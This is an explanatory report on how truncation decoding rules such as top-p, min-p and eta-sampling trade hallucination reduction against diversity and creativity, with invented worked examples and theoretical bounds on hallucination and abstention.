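# Confident decoding and the removal of improbable words as a defence against hallucination, and what it costs in variety and creativity

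## How a language model picks its next word, and what a cutoff removes

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. To write, it picks one of those words, adds it to the passage, and repeats the process. Researchers call the picking procedure decoding. It is separate from the trained network and easy to change, and the same network can produce repetitive text or gibberish depending on which procedure is used.

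Language models also produce hallucinations, which are statements presented as fact that are false or have no support in the source. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific detail, such as a name, date or reference. One of the oldest and least computationally demanding proposals for reducing both changes only the decoding step, favouring the most probable candidates and discarding the improbable ones. A long-standing concern is that text made only of probable words is dull. How well the proposal works, and how much it reduces variety, depends considerably on where the cutoff is set.

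### From scores to probabilities

The candidates are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 of them. At each step the network computes one number per token, the logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits $l_1, l_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. The difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. With $T=1$, a token whose logit is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, every token in the vocabulary could be selected, even one that makes no sense in context.

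$T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. Dividing the logits by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them and sharpens the distribution, while a temperature above 1 flattens it. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists the defaults as of July 2026: 0.6 in the settings file of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 in llama.cpp (a program for running open models) and 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI and Anthropic.

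The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a model has the passage "The capital of Australia is" and must choose the next word. It gives Canberra a probability of 0.62, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.06, "the" 0.03 and "a" 0.02, with the last 0.02 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Drawing from these probabilities unchanged, which researchers call pure sampling, produces Canberra 62% of the time and Sydney 25%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This raises Canberra to about 0.85 and lowers Sydney to 0.14 and Melbourne to below 0.01.

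Temperature 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, and the tail of improbable tokens starts to matter. Suppose the leftover 0.02 is spread evenly over 2,000 tokens, at 0.00001 each. After rescaling, each of those tokens is still unlikely, but there are so many that together they hold 77% of the probability, while Canberra holds less than 10%.

### Greedy decoding, beam search and the first cutoffs

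Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as the temperature goes to 0. In the example, greedy decoding always produces Canberra.

Greedy decoding can still miss the most probable sentence, because the probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a sentence can open with A (probability 0.5) or B (0.4), and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding picks A and ends with a sentence of probability 0.15, while the best sentence starting with B has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences at once. At each step it extends all of them with every possible token and keeps the $b$ results with the highest total probability, where $b$ is the beam width. With $b=2$ it would find the better sentence, which starts with B.

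In open-ended writing, a better search for probable text produces worse text. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, cite a result from machine translation in which the most probable output was usually the empty string. Fluent human prose contains many moderately improbable words.

The cutoff was introduced to neural text generation as a compromise between search and pure sampling. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained a model to write stories on about 300,000 examples from a Reddit forum and drew each word at random from the ten most probable. Beam search had produced short, generic sentences with phrases from the training text. Unrestricted sampling could pick a very unlikely word, which harms the text that follows because the model must continue from a passage unlike anything in its training.

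*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made cutoffs standard. The researchers had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web pages. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method and counted how many ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding looped in 73.66% of passages and beam search of width 16 in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human text. Loops reinforced themselves, because the probability of nearly every phrase the researchers tried rose with each repetition.

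Pure sampling looped in only 0.22% of passages, but its text was incoherent. One continuation of a story about stranded whales reported a migration of "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but whose combined probability is too high. Their measurements of perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to the model on average, are consistent with this explanation. Human text scored 12.38, greedy output 1.50 and pure sampling 22.73. Their remedy, which sampled only from the most probable tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, scored 13.13 and looped in 0.36% of passages.

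Newer, stronger models than GPT-2 also get stuck in loops. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran small and mid-sized open reasoning models on competition mathematics, and 50 to 61% of the greedy reasoning traces ended in a loop.

### Where each rule puts the cutoff

At each step, every truncation rule keeps a set of tokens, gives all others probability zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one again. The rules differ only in how they choose the set, and each choice is a guess about where the good tokens end.

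**Top-k** keeps the $k$ most probable tokens at every step, although the number of acceptable continuations varies. "The capital of Australia is" has one right answer, while "She walked into the" has hundreds of acceptable continuations. Holtzman and colleagues point out that a small $k$ makes text bland where many continuations are acceptable, while a large $k$ admits unsuitable tokens where few are, and rescaling then raises the probability of those tokens. With Fan's setting of $k=10$, the example keeps the five named tokens and five arbitrary ones from the tail.

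**Top-p**, or nucleus sampling, is the remedy of Holtzman and colleagues. It ranks the tokens and keeps the smallest top-ranked set $V$ for which

$$\sum_{x \in V} p(x) \ge p.$$

Top-p sampling assumes that good tokens hold a fixed share of the probability, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context. With $p=0.9$, Canberra and Sydney together reach only 0.87, so Melbourne is also kept, which brings the total to 0.93. After rescaling, the three tokens have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.06.

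The weakness of top-p sampling is that it can remove a reasonable word merely because more probable words have already reached the threshold $p$. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, give the example of "My name", after which GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.96 to "is". With $p=0.95$, the cutoff removes every other word, including "was", which would also be good English.

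**Min-p** compares each token with the front-runner and keeps those that satisfy

$$p(x) \ge p_{\min} \cdot \max_u p(u).$$

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which proposed this cutoff as a sampling rule, recommends a $p_{\min}$ between 0.05 and 0.1. It reasons that a high probability for the top token suggests the model is confident, so the threshold for other tokens should rise, while a low one suggests that many tokens are plausible. In the example, a $p_{\min}$ of 0.1 sets the threshold at 0.062. This narrowly excludes Melbourne, at 0.06, and leaves Canberra and Sydney at about 0.71 and 0.29. A $p_{\min}$ of 0.05 lowers the threshold to 0.031, which keeps Melbourne.

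**Epsilon-sampling** keeps every token with $p(x) > \varepsilon$ for some small fixed $\varepsilon$. Hewitt and colleagues derived it from an explicit picture of what a language model is. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{model}} = \lambda P^{*} + (1-\lambda) Q$$

$P^{*}$ is the distribution of real human text, and $Q$ is a nearly uniform layer of probability over the whole vocabulary. Training explains the layer, because the penalty for a word that does occur grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, so a model does better to hedge everywhere. Since $Q$ gives each single token very little, any token above a small threshold must owe its probability to $P^{*}$. ("Real" here means that people write it, which is no guarantee that it is true.)

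A fixed floor fails in wide-open contexts. After the word "The" at the start of a text, top-p on GPT-2 admits more than ten thousand words, many of them below any practical $\varepsilon$. **Eta-sampling** therefore lowers the floor when the distribution is spread out:

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon,\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-h}\right), \qquad h = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

The entropy is $h$, and $e^{h}$ can be read as the number of equally likely options that would give the same uncertainty. With the paper's ballpark value of $\varepsilon = 0.0009$, the second term applies only when that number exceeds 33. In the Australia example, $e^{h}$ is about 3.4, so both rules keep the same five named tokens, including "the" and "a".

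**Locally typical sampling** is based on psycholinguistic evidence that people avoid words that carry very much or very little information. Meister and colleagues conclude from this that a natural word should be about as surprising as the average word in its position. The rule ranks tokens by the distance $|h + \ln p(x)|$ between their surprise and the entropy, and keeps the closest ones until their probabilities sum to $\tau$. With $\tau=0.9$ it keeps the same three cities as top-p. With $\tau=0.2$, a value Meister and colleagues tried for stories, it keeps only Sydney and removes Canberra, the right answer, because Canberra is too predictable. Hewitt and colleagues had noted in general terms that the rule can remove the most probable words.

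**Top-nσ** works on the logits directly. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, looked at the logits of Llama models and saw a large bell-shaped mass of irrelevant tokens with a few far above it, the highest usually more than ten standard deviations over the mean. They read the mass as noise. Their rule measures down from the top and keeps tokens with

$$l_i \ge \max_j l_j - n\sigma,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the logits and $n$ is usually 1. The example needs an extra assumption here, since real tail logits scatter. With $\sigma=1.9$, which Tang and colleagues treat as typical, Sydney stays (its logit lies 0.91 below Canberra's) and Melbourne, at 2.34 below, goes.

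Sydney is the most probable wrong answer, and none of the usual settings removes it. Rescaling raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.27 under top-p and 0.29 under min-p. P-less, a newer and stricter rule that was among those Roush and colleagues tested, does remove it. It keeps only tokens at least as probable as the chance that two independent draws give the same token. That chance is about 0.45 here, so only Canberra remains.

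### Temperature before or after the cutoff

The settings above assume temperature 1. At other temperatures, the result can depend on whether the software applies temperature before or after the cutoff. According to Roush and colleagues, three of the common engines for running open models (Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang) apply temperature first, while llama.cpp applies the cutoff first by default.

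The table shows the example both ways, with the leftover probability of 0.02 split equally among 2,000 tokens. If the cutoff is applied before the temperature, the tokens kept are those in the middle column at every temperature.

| Rule | Kept at temperature 1 | Kept when temperature 2 comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k=10$ | five named tokens, five others | the same ten |
| Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 1,747 tokens |
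| Min-p, $p_{\min}=0.1$ | Canberra, Sydney | five named tokens |
| Epsilon, $\varepsilon=0.0003$ | five named tokens | all 2,005 tokens |
| Eta, $\varepsilon=0.0009$ | five named tokens | all 2,005 tokens |
| Locally typical, $\tau=0.9$ | Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | everything except Canberra |
| Top-nσ, $n=1$, $\sigma=1.9$ | Canberra, Sydney | the same two |

Temperature doesn't affect which tokens top-k keeps, because it never changes their ranking. Tang and colleagues prove that top-nσ also keeps the same tokens at any temperature. Dividing all logits by $T$ also divides their maximum and standard deviation by $T$, so the condition for keeping a token becomes $l_i/T \ge (\max_j l_j - n\sigma)/T$, and the $T$ cancels. The method in *Min-k Sampling* (2026) has the same property. It looks for the steepest drop in the sorted logits and measures each drop as a fraction of the whole range,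 so the temperature cancels there too.

Temperature changes which tokens min-p keeps. With a threshold of 0.1, min-p keeps every token whose logit is within $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$ of the top one. Temperature 2 halves every gap, so tokens that were originally up to 4.6 below the top now qualify. In general, min-p after temperature $T$ keeps the tokens that a threshold of $p_{\min}^{\,T}$ would have kept on the original distribution. Here that is $0.1^2$, or one hundredth of the top token's probability. Top-p loosens much more, because it must collect 90% of the probability and the tail now holds most of it. Below temperature 1, both rules become stricter. At 0.5, top-p needs only Canberra and Sydney to pass 0.9.

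The tail in the invented example is not exaggerated. At one step of a science-fiction story by Llama-3.1-8B, Roush and colleagues counted the tokens each rule kept at temperatures 1 and 2. Top-p 0.9 went from 4 tokens to 51,845, min-p went from 4 to 8, and top-nσ kept the same 3. To test whether the growing set causes the damage, they also chose each set at temperature 1 and applied the higher temperature only within it. On a benchmark of long structured output scored by fixed rules, min-p at temperature 2 then reached 25%, compared with 15% in the usual order, where temperature is applied before the cutoff. The nominal setting is therefore a rather poor guide by itself to how many tokens are kept, since top-p 0.9 can mean three candidates or most of the vocabulary.

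### From fluency to a defence against hallucination

Researchers originally designed all of these rules to improve the quality of generated text, not to make it more truthful. Fan and colleagues wanted better stories, Holtzman and colleagues wanted text without loops or gibberish, and Hewitt and colleagues wanted long documents that readers would find plausible. La Rosa describes the whole family of rules as a way to keep open-ended text coherent at high temperature, which researchers have only recently begun to test on questions with checkable answers.

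The claim that a cutoff protects factual accuracy came with the newer rules. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a sentence that defines a rainbow as the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. The model gives "light" a 98.3% probability as the next word. Temperature 3 cuts that to 34.4%, and top-p raises it only to 38.2%, leaving "water" and "moisture" among the candidates. Min-p raises it to 80.9% and leaves "sunlight" as the only other candidate, at 19.1%. They conclude that min-p maintains "factual accuracy" where the model is confident. Their example is a single sentence at a temperature hardly anyone uses for factual work, but the idea behind it is worth stating properly.

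The strongest argument for this defence is that improbable tokens should be disproportionately wrong, at least where a sentence calls for a specific detail. A fact that appears many times in the training text appears in much the same form each time, so its probability is concentrated on one or two tokens. Errors about it vary, so their probability is spread over many tokens. The hedging layer that Hewitt and colleagues describe sits below these errors in probability and has no connection to the facts. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (Li, Zenn and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support, citing a finding that low-probability tokens go together with high epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from missing knowledge.

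The case for a cutoff is stronger for longer texts. If the tail holds 2% of the probability at each step, the chance of drawing from it at least once in 100 steps is 87%. One error also usually leads to others, because each later token has to continue the text that contains it. After a wrong first name, the most fluent continuation may well be the biography of a person who never existed. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate this with a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. When they mixed a little uniform probability into its predictions, a single draw that created a word sequence absent from its training data turned everything after it into nonsense.

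A defender can add that adaptive rules such as min-p and eta-sampling reduce variety very little. They keep most continuations where many are reasonable and the distribution is flat, and apply a stricter cutoff where only one is right. They also need no retraining, reference library or second model. The defence is weakest where it treats improbable words as false ones. A cutoff uses only probabilities, and a false answer can be highly probable, as Sydney is when a model is asked for the capital of Australia.

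What counts as an error also depends on whether the task calls for factuality, which is agreement with the world, or faithfulness, which is agreement with a supplied source. In 1920 Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne, so a model summarising a newspaper from that year would be unfaithful to it if it wrote that parliament met in Canberra, even though parliament meets there today. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. A decoding rule could improve factuality but not faithfulness, or the reverse, because a supplied source changes which tokens are probable.

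### Diversity, novelty and creativity

The cost side needs its own distinctions. Diversity is how much outputs differ, and researchers measure it within a text or between texts. For the first, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, take all runs of two, three and four consecutive tokens, compute for each length the share that is distinct, and multiply:

$$\text{Div} = 100 \cdot \prod_{n=2}^{4} \frac{\text{distinct runs of } n \text{ tokens}}{\text{all runs of } n \text{ tokens}}$$

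A text that never repeats a pair of tokens scores 100, and a text stuck in a loop scores close to 0. Holtzman and colleagues measured differences between texts with Self-BLEU, which compares the wording of each output with all the others, so a lower score means less overlap and more diversity. Human passages scored 0.31, compared with 0.50 for greedy output, 0.32 for top-p sampling at 0.95 and 0.28 for pure sampling.

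Both measures capture only variety of wording. Ten stories can share almost no phrases and still have the same plot, so diversity of meaning has to be measured separately, usually by human readers or another model. A high diversity score also doesn't necessarily mean the text is good. Pure sampling scored as more diverse than human writing on Self-BLEU, and Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that high lexical diversity may only reflect incoherence.

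Novelty is how far an output departs from what is usual. A novel output is creative only if it is also apt or useful, which is close to what Fan and colleagues meant by stories both "viable and novel". The umidauda is novel but not useful. A cutoff lowers novelty almost by definition, because the improbable tokens are the unusual ones. Its effect on creativity depends on how many of the discarded tokens would have been apt.

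## Which errors a cutoff can remove in theory

A cutoff can only remove errors to which the model gives little probability, so its value against hallucination depends on why models give errors any probability. One explanation is that training leaves a little probability on every token, and a cutoff works well against the resulting errors. Another is that the training text did not establish the answer, in which case a cutoff helps very little.

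### Undoing the smoothing

The mixture proposed by Hewitt and colleagues, real text plus a nearly uniform layer, makes truncation a kind of "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the set of words that real text could contain. They assume that the layer holds a limited share of the probability and that no token's part of it is far above an equal part. A token that never follows the passage in real text gets all its probability from the layer, so

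$$P_{\text{model}}(x) \le \frac{c\,(1-\bar\lambda)}{|V|},$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is the smallest weight that real text can have in the mixture, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $c$ is how many times an equal part a token can receive. With 50,000 tokens, $\bar\lambda = 0.8$ and $c = 1.5$, the bound is 0.000006. Such tokens could hold up to a fifth of the probability between them, and yet any floor above 0.000006 removes every one. The epsilon threshold of 0.0003 that Hewitt and colleagues give as an example is 50 times higher.

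A cutoff can be judged by how much of real text's probability it discards and how much probability it leaves on words that real text would never contain. A floor exactly at the bound leaves no probability on those words and discards no more of real text's probability than necessary. No cutoff is guaranteed to keep every good word, because a real continuation can be arbitrarily rare.

Even perfect desmoothing would not remove "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, because people do write that it is. The version of desmoothing behind eta-sampling also assumes that the smoothing layer is thinner where many continuations are possible, which Hewitt and colleagues call probably their "most tenuous assumption".

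### How small risks add up

If each token has a probability $q$ of being bad, given that all the earlier ones were good, the chance of at least one bad token in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 200$, about the length of a long paragraph, the chance of at least one bad token is 87%, the same as for the 2% tail over 100 steps. To keep it below 5%, $q$ would have to be under 0.00026, or one bad token in about 3,900.

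The calculation assumes that every token carries the same risk. If half of all texts had a risk of 2% per token and the other half had none, the average would still be 1%, but only 49% of texts would contain a bad token. Factual errors probably cluster like this, since a biography of an obscure person has many risky tokens and one of a famous person has few. Also, a bad token often makes a sentence odd without making it untrue.

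A cutoff removes only the part of $q$ that comes from improbable tokens. Suppose a fifth of the 1% risk comes from tokens that are wrong but probable. Removing the other four fifths leaves a risk of 0.2% per token, so 33% of 200-token texts still contain an error.

### Why a threshold cannot sort good tokens from bad

The desmoothing argument depends on the excess probability being spread almost evenly. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, do without that assumption. Their theorem needs only a limit on how far the model underrates any token: its probability $\hat p_j$ must be at least $e^{-\delta}$ times the true probability $p^*_j$. Since probabilities sum to one, a model that underrates nothing by much cannot overrate anything by much either:

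$$\hat p_i = 1-\sum_{j\neq i}\hat p_j \;\le\; 1-e^{-\delta}(1-p^*_i) \;\le\; p^*_i + \left(1-e^{-\delta}\right).$$

A token with a true probability of zero can therefore have a model probability of at most $1-e^{-\delta}$, so a threshold at or above that value removes all such tokens.

The guarantee holds at a threshold of 0.05 only if the model gives every token at least 95% of its true probability, and at a threshold of 0.0003 only if it gives every token at least 99.97%. No real model is likely to be that accurate on every token. The condition is this strict because the theorem covers the worst case, in which all the excess probability lands on a single bad token. The theorem therefore explains why cutting the tail should help, but it doesn't justify the settings in common use.

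Finlayson and colleagues then look at one known source of the errors, the softmax bottleneck. The last layer of a language model computes all the logits by multiplying a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, by a fixed matrix $W$. In the GPT-2 models they tested, the hidden state has around a thousand numbers and the vocabulary about 50,000 tokens, so the model cannot set every token's probability independently. Raising the logit of one token also changes the logits of others, including some that the context rules out. If the true log-probabilities vary across contexts in more independent directions than the hidden state allows, some error remains no matter how long the model is trained.

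Errors of this kind can also occur outside the tail. If a bad token is more probable than a good one, any threshold that removes the bad token also removes the good one.

Finlayson and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has three tokens and a single number as its hidden state. The model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. They assume that no true probability is more than 1.9 times the model's, and that training has found the best possible hidden state. The second assumption implies $W^{\top}p^* = W^{\top}\hat p$, where $W$ is the model's output matrix, $p^*$ the true distribution and $\hat p$ the model's. True probabilities of 0, 0.70 and 0.30 satisfy both conditions, so the token at 0.33 may have a true probability of zero. The other two tokens have a true probability above zero in every solution. The safe choice is to drop the token at 0.33 and keep the one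 at 0.17, which no threshold can do because a threshold removes the least probable tokens first.

They built a decoder that runs this check and tested it on GPT-2. At settings close to greedy decoding, the largest model scored 89.6 with the new decoder and 87.1 with eta-sampling on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text. At a strict setting, human readers preferred the new decoder's text in 48% of comparisons and eta-sampling's in 47%. Neither test measured whether the text was true. *Decoding Game* (2024) objects that the bottleneck may not account for all the sources of overestimation, and that nobody has shown why multiplying all the surviving probabilities by the same constant should be the best repair. The second objection matters for factual accuracy because this multiplication raises the probability of Sydney when a cutoff keeps it.

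### Four invented questions

These theories concern tokens that nobody would write. For factual questions, a cutoff's effect depends on where the right answer ranks among the probable ones. Four invented questions show the difference. Each answer is treated as a single token, and the cutoff is top-p at 0.9, a fairly mild setting.

The first question is about a well-known fact. The right answer has probability 0.90, and the remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over wrong answers. Plain sampling is wrong 10% of the time. Top-p and greedy decoding both keep only the right answer, so the error falls to zero.

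If a person's birthday was not in the training text and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, plain sampling is right once in 365 tries. Top-p keeps 329 dates. This removes the right date in about 10% of cases and makes it slightly more likely to be chosen in the rest, and the two effects cancel exactly. Greedy decoding picks one date and repeats it each time the question is asked, which makes the guess look like knowledge. Averaged over many people, the error rate is 99.7% under all three methods.

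On the third question, the training text often repeats a misconception. The misconception has probability 0.6, the right answer 0.3, and a tail of other wrong answers 0.1. Top-p removes the tail and rescales the rest to 0.67 and 0.33, so the error falls only from 70% to 67%. Greedy decoding is wrong every time. In general, if wrong answers with a combined probability $w$ rank above a right answer with probability $r$, a cutoff that keeps the top-ranked tokens can't bring the error below $w/(w+r)$. A cutoff strict enough to remove the right answer raises the error to 100%.

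The last question asks for a European city and has many right answers. The model gives 20 of them a probability of 0.05 each. No method makes an error, but top-p removes two of the cities and greedy decoding removes 19.

| | Plain sampling | Top-p, $p=0.9$ | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, well-known fact | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Error, unknown birthday | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Error, misconception | 70% | 67% | 100% |
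| Error, European city | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Different cities expected in 100 tries | 20 | 18 | 1 |

The misconception makes greedy decoding look worse than it usually is. Much depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. Suppose that on many questions a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and its runner-up 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other answers. If the model is calibrated, the top answer is right 60% of the time, so greedy decoding has an accuracy of 0.60. Plain sampling is right only when it happens to draw the correct answer, so its accuracy is about $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.45$. Top-p sampling that keeps only the top two answers has an accuracy of 0.50.

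The same holds for any calibrated distribution. On average, greedy decoding makes no more errors than sampling, because sampling's expected accuracy, $\sum_i p_i^2$, is never larger than greedy decoding's, which is the largest $p_i$. However, greedy decoding always misses the questions where the most probable answer is a misconception, some of which sampling would get right. The advantage can reverse when calibration fails. If the top answer were right for only 30% of these questions and the runner-up for 60%, greedy decoding would be wrong 70% of the time and plain sampling 64%.

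### Facts that appear once in training

A cutoff can't remove the error a model makes when it doesn't know someone's birthday. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give a theory of how common such errors should be. They prove a lower bound on the hallucination rate of a calibrated model, even one trained on error-free text.

Their bound concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. It depends on the share of training documents whose fact appears exactly once. According to the Good-Turing estimate, a classical result in statistics, this share is close to the probability that the next document contains a fact not seen before. If 20% of the entries in a long diary of bird sightings are of species seen only once, the next sighting should have about a 20% chance of being a new species.

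A calibrated model must reflect this and put about 20% of its probability on statements it has not seen. It has no way to tell the true unseen statements from the false ones, however, and there are vastly more false ones. Nearly all of the 20% therefore falls on falsehoods. In the simplest version, with probability at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; m - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|F|}{|H|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt n}.$$

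Here $m$ is the share of facts seen once, $|F|$ the number of facts, $|H|$ the number of possible hallucinations, and $n$ the number of training documents. With a million documents, $m = 0.2$, and a million possible hallucinations for each fact, a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its statements.

The theorem has quite restrictive conditions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact, always a true one.
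- Falsehoods greatly outnumber facts.
- Given the training text, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. (A weaker version allows these to differ by a bounded factor.)
- The model writes without a prompt.
- Calibration applies to pieces of information, however the model words them, and not to single tokens.

Kalai and Vempala stress the last condition. Old models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated token by token but mostly produced gibberish.

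Several kinds of error also fall outside the bound. Arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about it. References to published articles tend to appear in many places, so Kalai and Vempala conclude that fabricated references must have another cause, such as limited capacity. The argument does not extend to faithfulness either, because a summary can in principle be checked against its source.

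Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a prompt and may reply "I don't know". They compare writing with a classification task in which half the examples are valid responses from the training distribution and half are random errors. To classify a response, they apply a cutoff: it counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. Then

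$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{misclassification rate}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \text{miscalibration},$$

with $|V|$ now standing for the largest number of valid responses to any prompt. The theorem holds for any model, provided that the training distribution contains only valid responses. It is informative when errors far outnumber valid responses and miscalibration, which here means a mismatch at that one cutoff, is small. The connection with truncation is fairly direct: where a cutoff on whole answers fails to separate true from false, a calibrated model must also produce many false answers.

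For arbitrary facts they derive a more specific bound. Each prompt has one right answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and there is only one way to write it. The training text contains either that answer or "I don't know". With probability at least 99%, the error rate is then at least

$$s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \text{miscalibration},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $s$ the share of them whose prompt appears with an answer exactly once. For birthdays, $|E|$ is 364. With 100 million examples and $s = 0.2$, a calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. The bound is also nearly tight, since Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most about $s$.

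The value $s$ is not a forecast for any particular model. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to turn the earlier bound into an equation with fixed coefficients, but the coefficients varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

### Does a cutoff escape the bound?

Formally, a cutoff can allow fewer errors than the two bounds would otherwise require, because both subtract miscalibration, and a cutoff creates miscalibration by moving probability from the tokens it removes to those it keeps. If a model writes without a prompt, a strict enough cutoff might confine it to statements that the training text repeats many times, and it might then make no errors. This doesn't work when a user asks for an unknown birthday, because every date is equally improbable and rescaling gives all the probability to whichever dates remain.

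Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show why giving up calibration is not enough. They work in the framework of Kalai and Vempala and keep two of its conditions: there are at most $K$ facts, far fewer than the possible statements, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They require neither calibration nor equal expected frequencies. Let $g(U)$ be the probability that the model produces a statement absent from its training text, and $|U|$ the number of such statements. For any $\delta$ between $K/|U|$ and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

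$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta\,|U|}\right).$$

If $K/|U|$ is one in a million and $\delta$ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of what the model adds to its training text is false. Das and Srivastava explain the result as a choice between spreading probability over many statements, most of which are false, and concentrating it on one, which is almost certainly false because nothing distinguishes it from the rest. In the example of the unknown birthday, plain sampling spreads the probability and greedy decoding concentrates it. In this framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training text avoids hallucination entirely.

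The condition that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true is strong. It excludes any inference from what the model has seen, which is much of what language models are used for. The theorem is best read as a result about facts that can't be inferred from others, such as a person's birthday or what they ate for lunch.

### Declining to answer

A model can avoid hallucinating without finding the right date if it abstains, meaning that it declines to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after the first pass on raw text. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Its error rate can fall below the bound because it is badly calibrated as a model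 of text.

A cutoff can favour an abstention or remove it, and the format of the answer can decide which. Suppose that a model asked for an unknown birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.05 and divides the other 0.95 evenly among the dates. If dates begin with the month, the first token is either "I", at 0.05, or one of twelve months, at 0.07 to 0.08 each. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the twelve months, which together hold 0.95, and removes "I". The error rate rises from 94.7% under plain sampling to 99.7%. Greedy decoding also picks a month. If dates begin with the day, no day has a probability above about 0.03, so "I" is the most probable first token and greedy decoding abstains every time.

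A deliberate abstention rule needs a standard for when to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-t/(1-t)$ for an error. An answer with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q > t$. At $t = 0.75$ an error costs 3 points, so guessing a birthday loses almost 3 points on average. Most benchmarks give no credit for abstaining and set no penalty for errors. A guess then gains 1/365 of a point and "I don't know" gains nothing, so developers who optimise for these benchmarks end up rewarding guesses.

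With $t = 0.75$, the rule answers the well-known fact among the four invented questions and abstains on the birthday. It also abstains on the misconception, whose top answer has a probability of only 0.6, but with $t = 0.5$ it would give that wrong answer. Each European city has a probability of only 0.05, so a rule based on the probability of a single answer would abstain even though every answer is right. The rule therefore has to use the probability that an answer is correct, which is different from the probability of its wording.

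According to *I-CALM* (2026), researchers get a model to abstain either by training it to do so or by wrapping an unchanged model in a procedure that decides when to refuse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested a simple wrapper on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026). The model answered each of 4,326 factual questions twice, independently, and abstained if it judged that the two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers.

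Confident decoding can disable a wrapper that compares two answers from the model and abstains if they differ. With plain sampling, two guesses at an unknown birthday agree about once in 365 tries, so the model abstains almost every time. Strictly greedy decoding produces the same answer both times, so every wrong guess passes the check.

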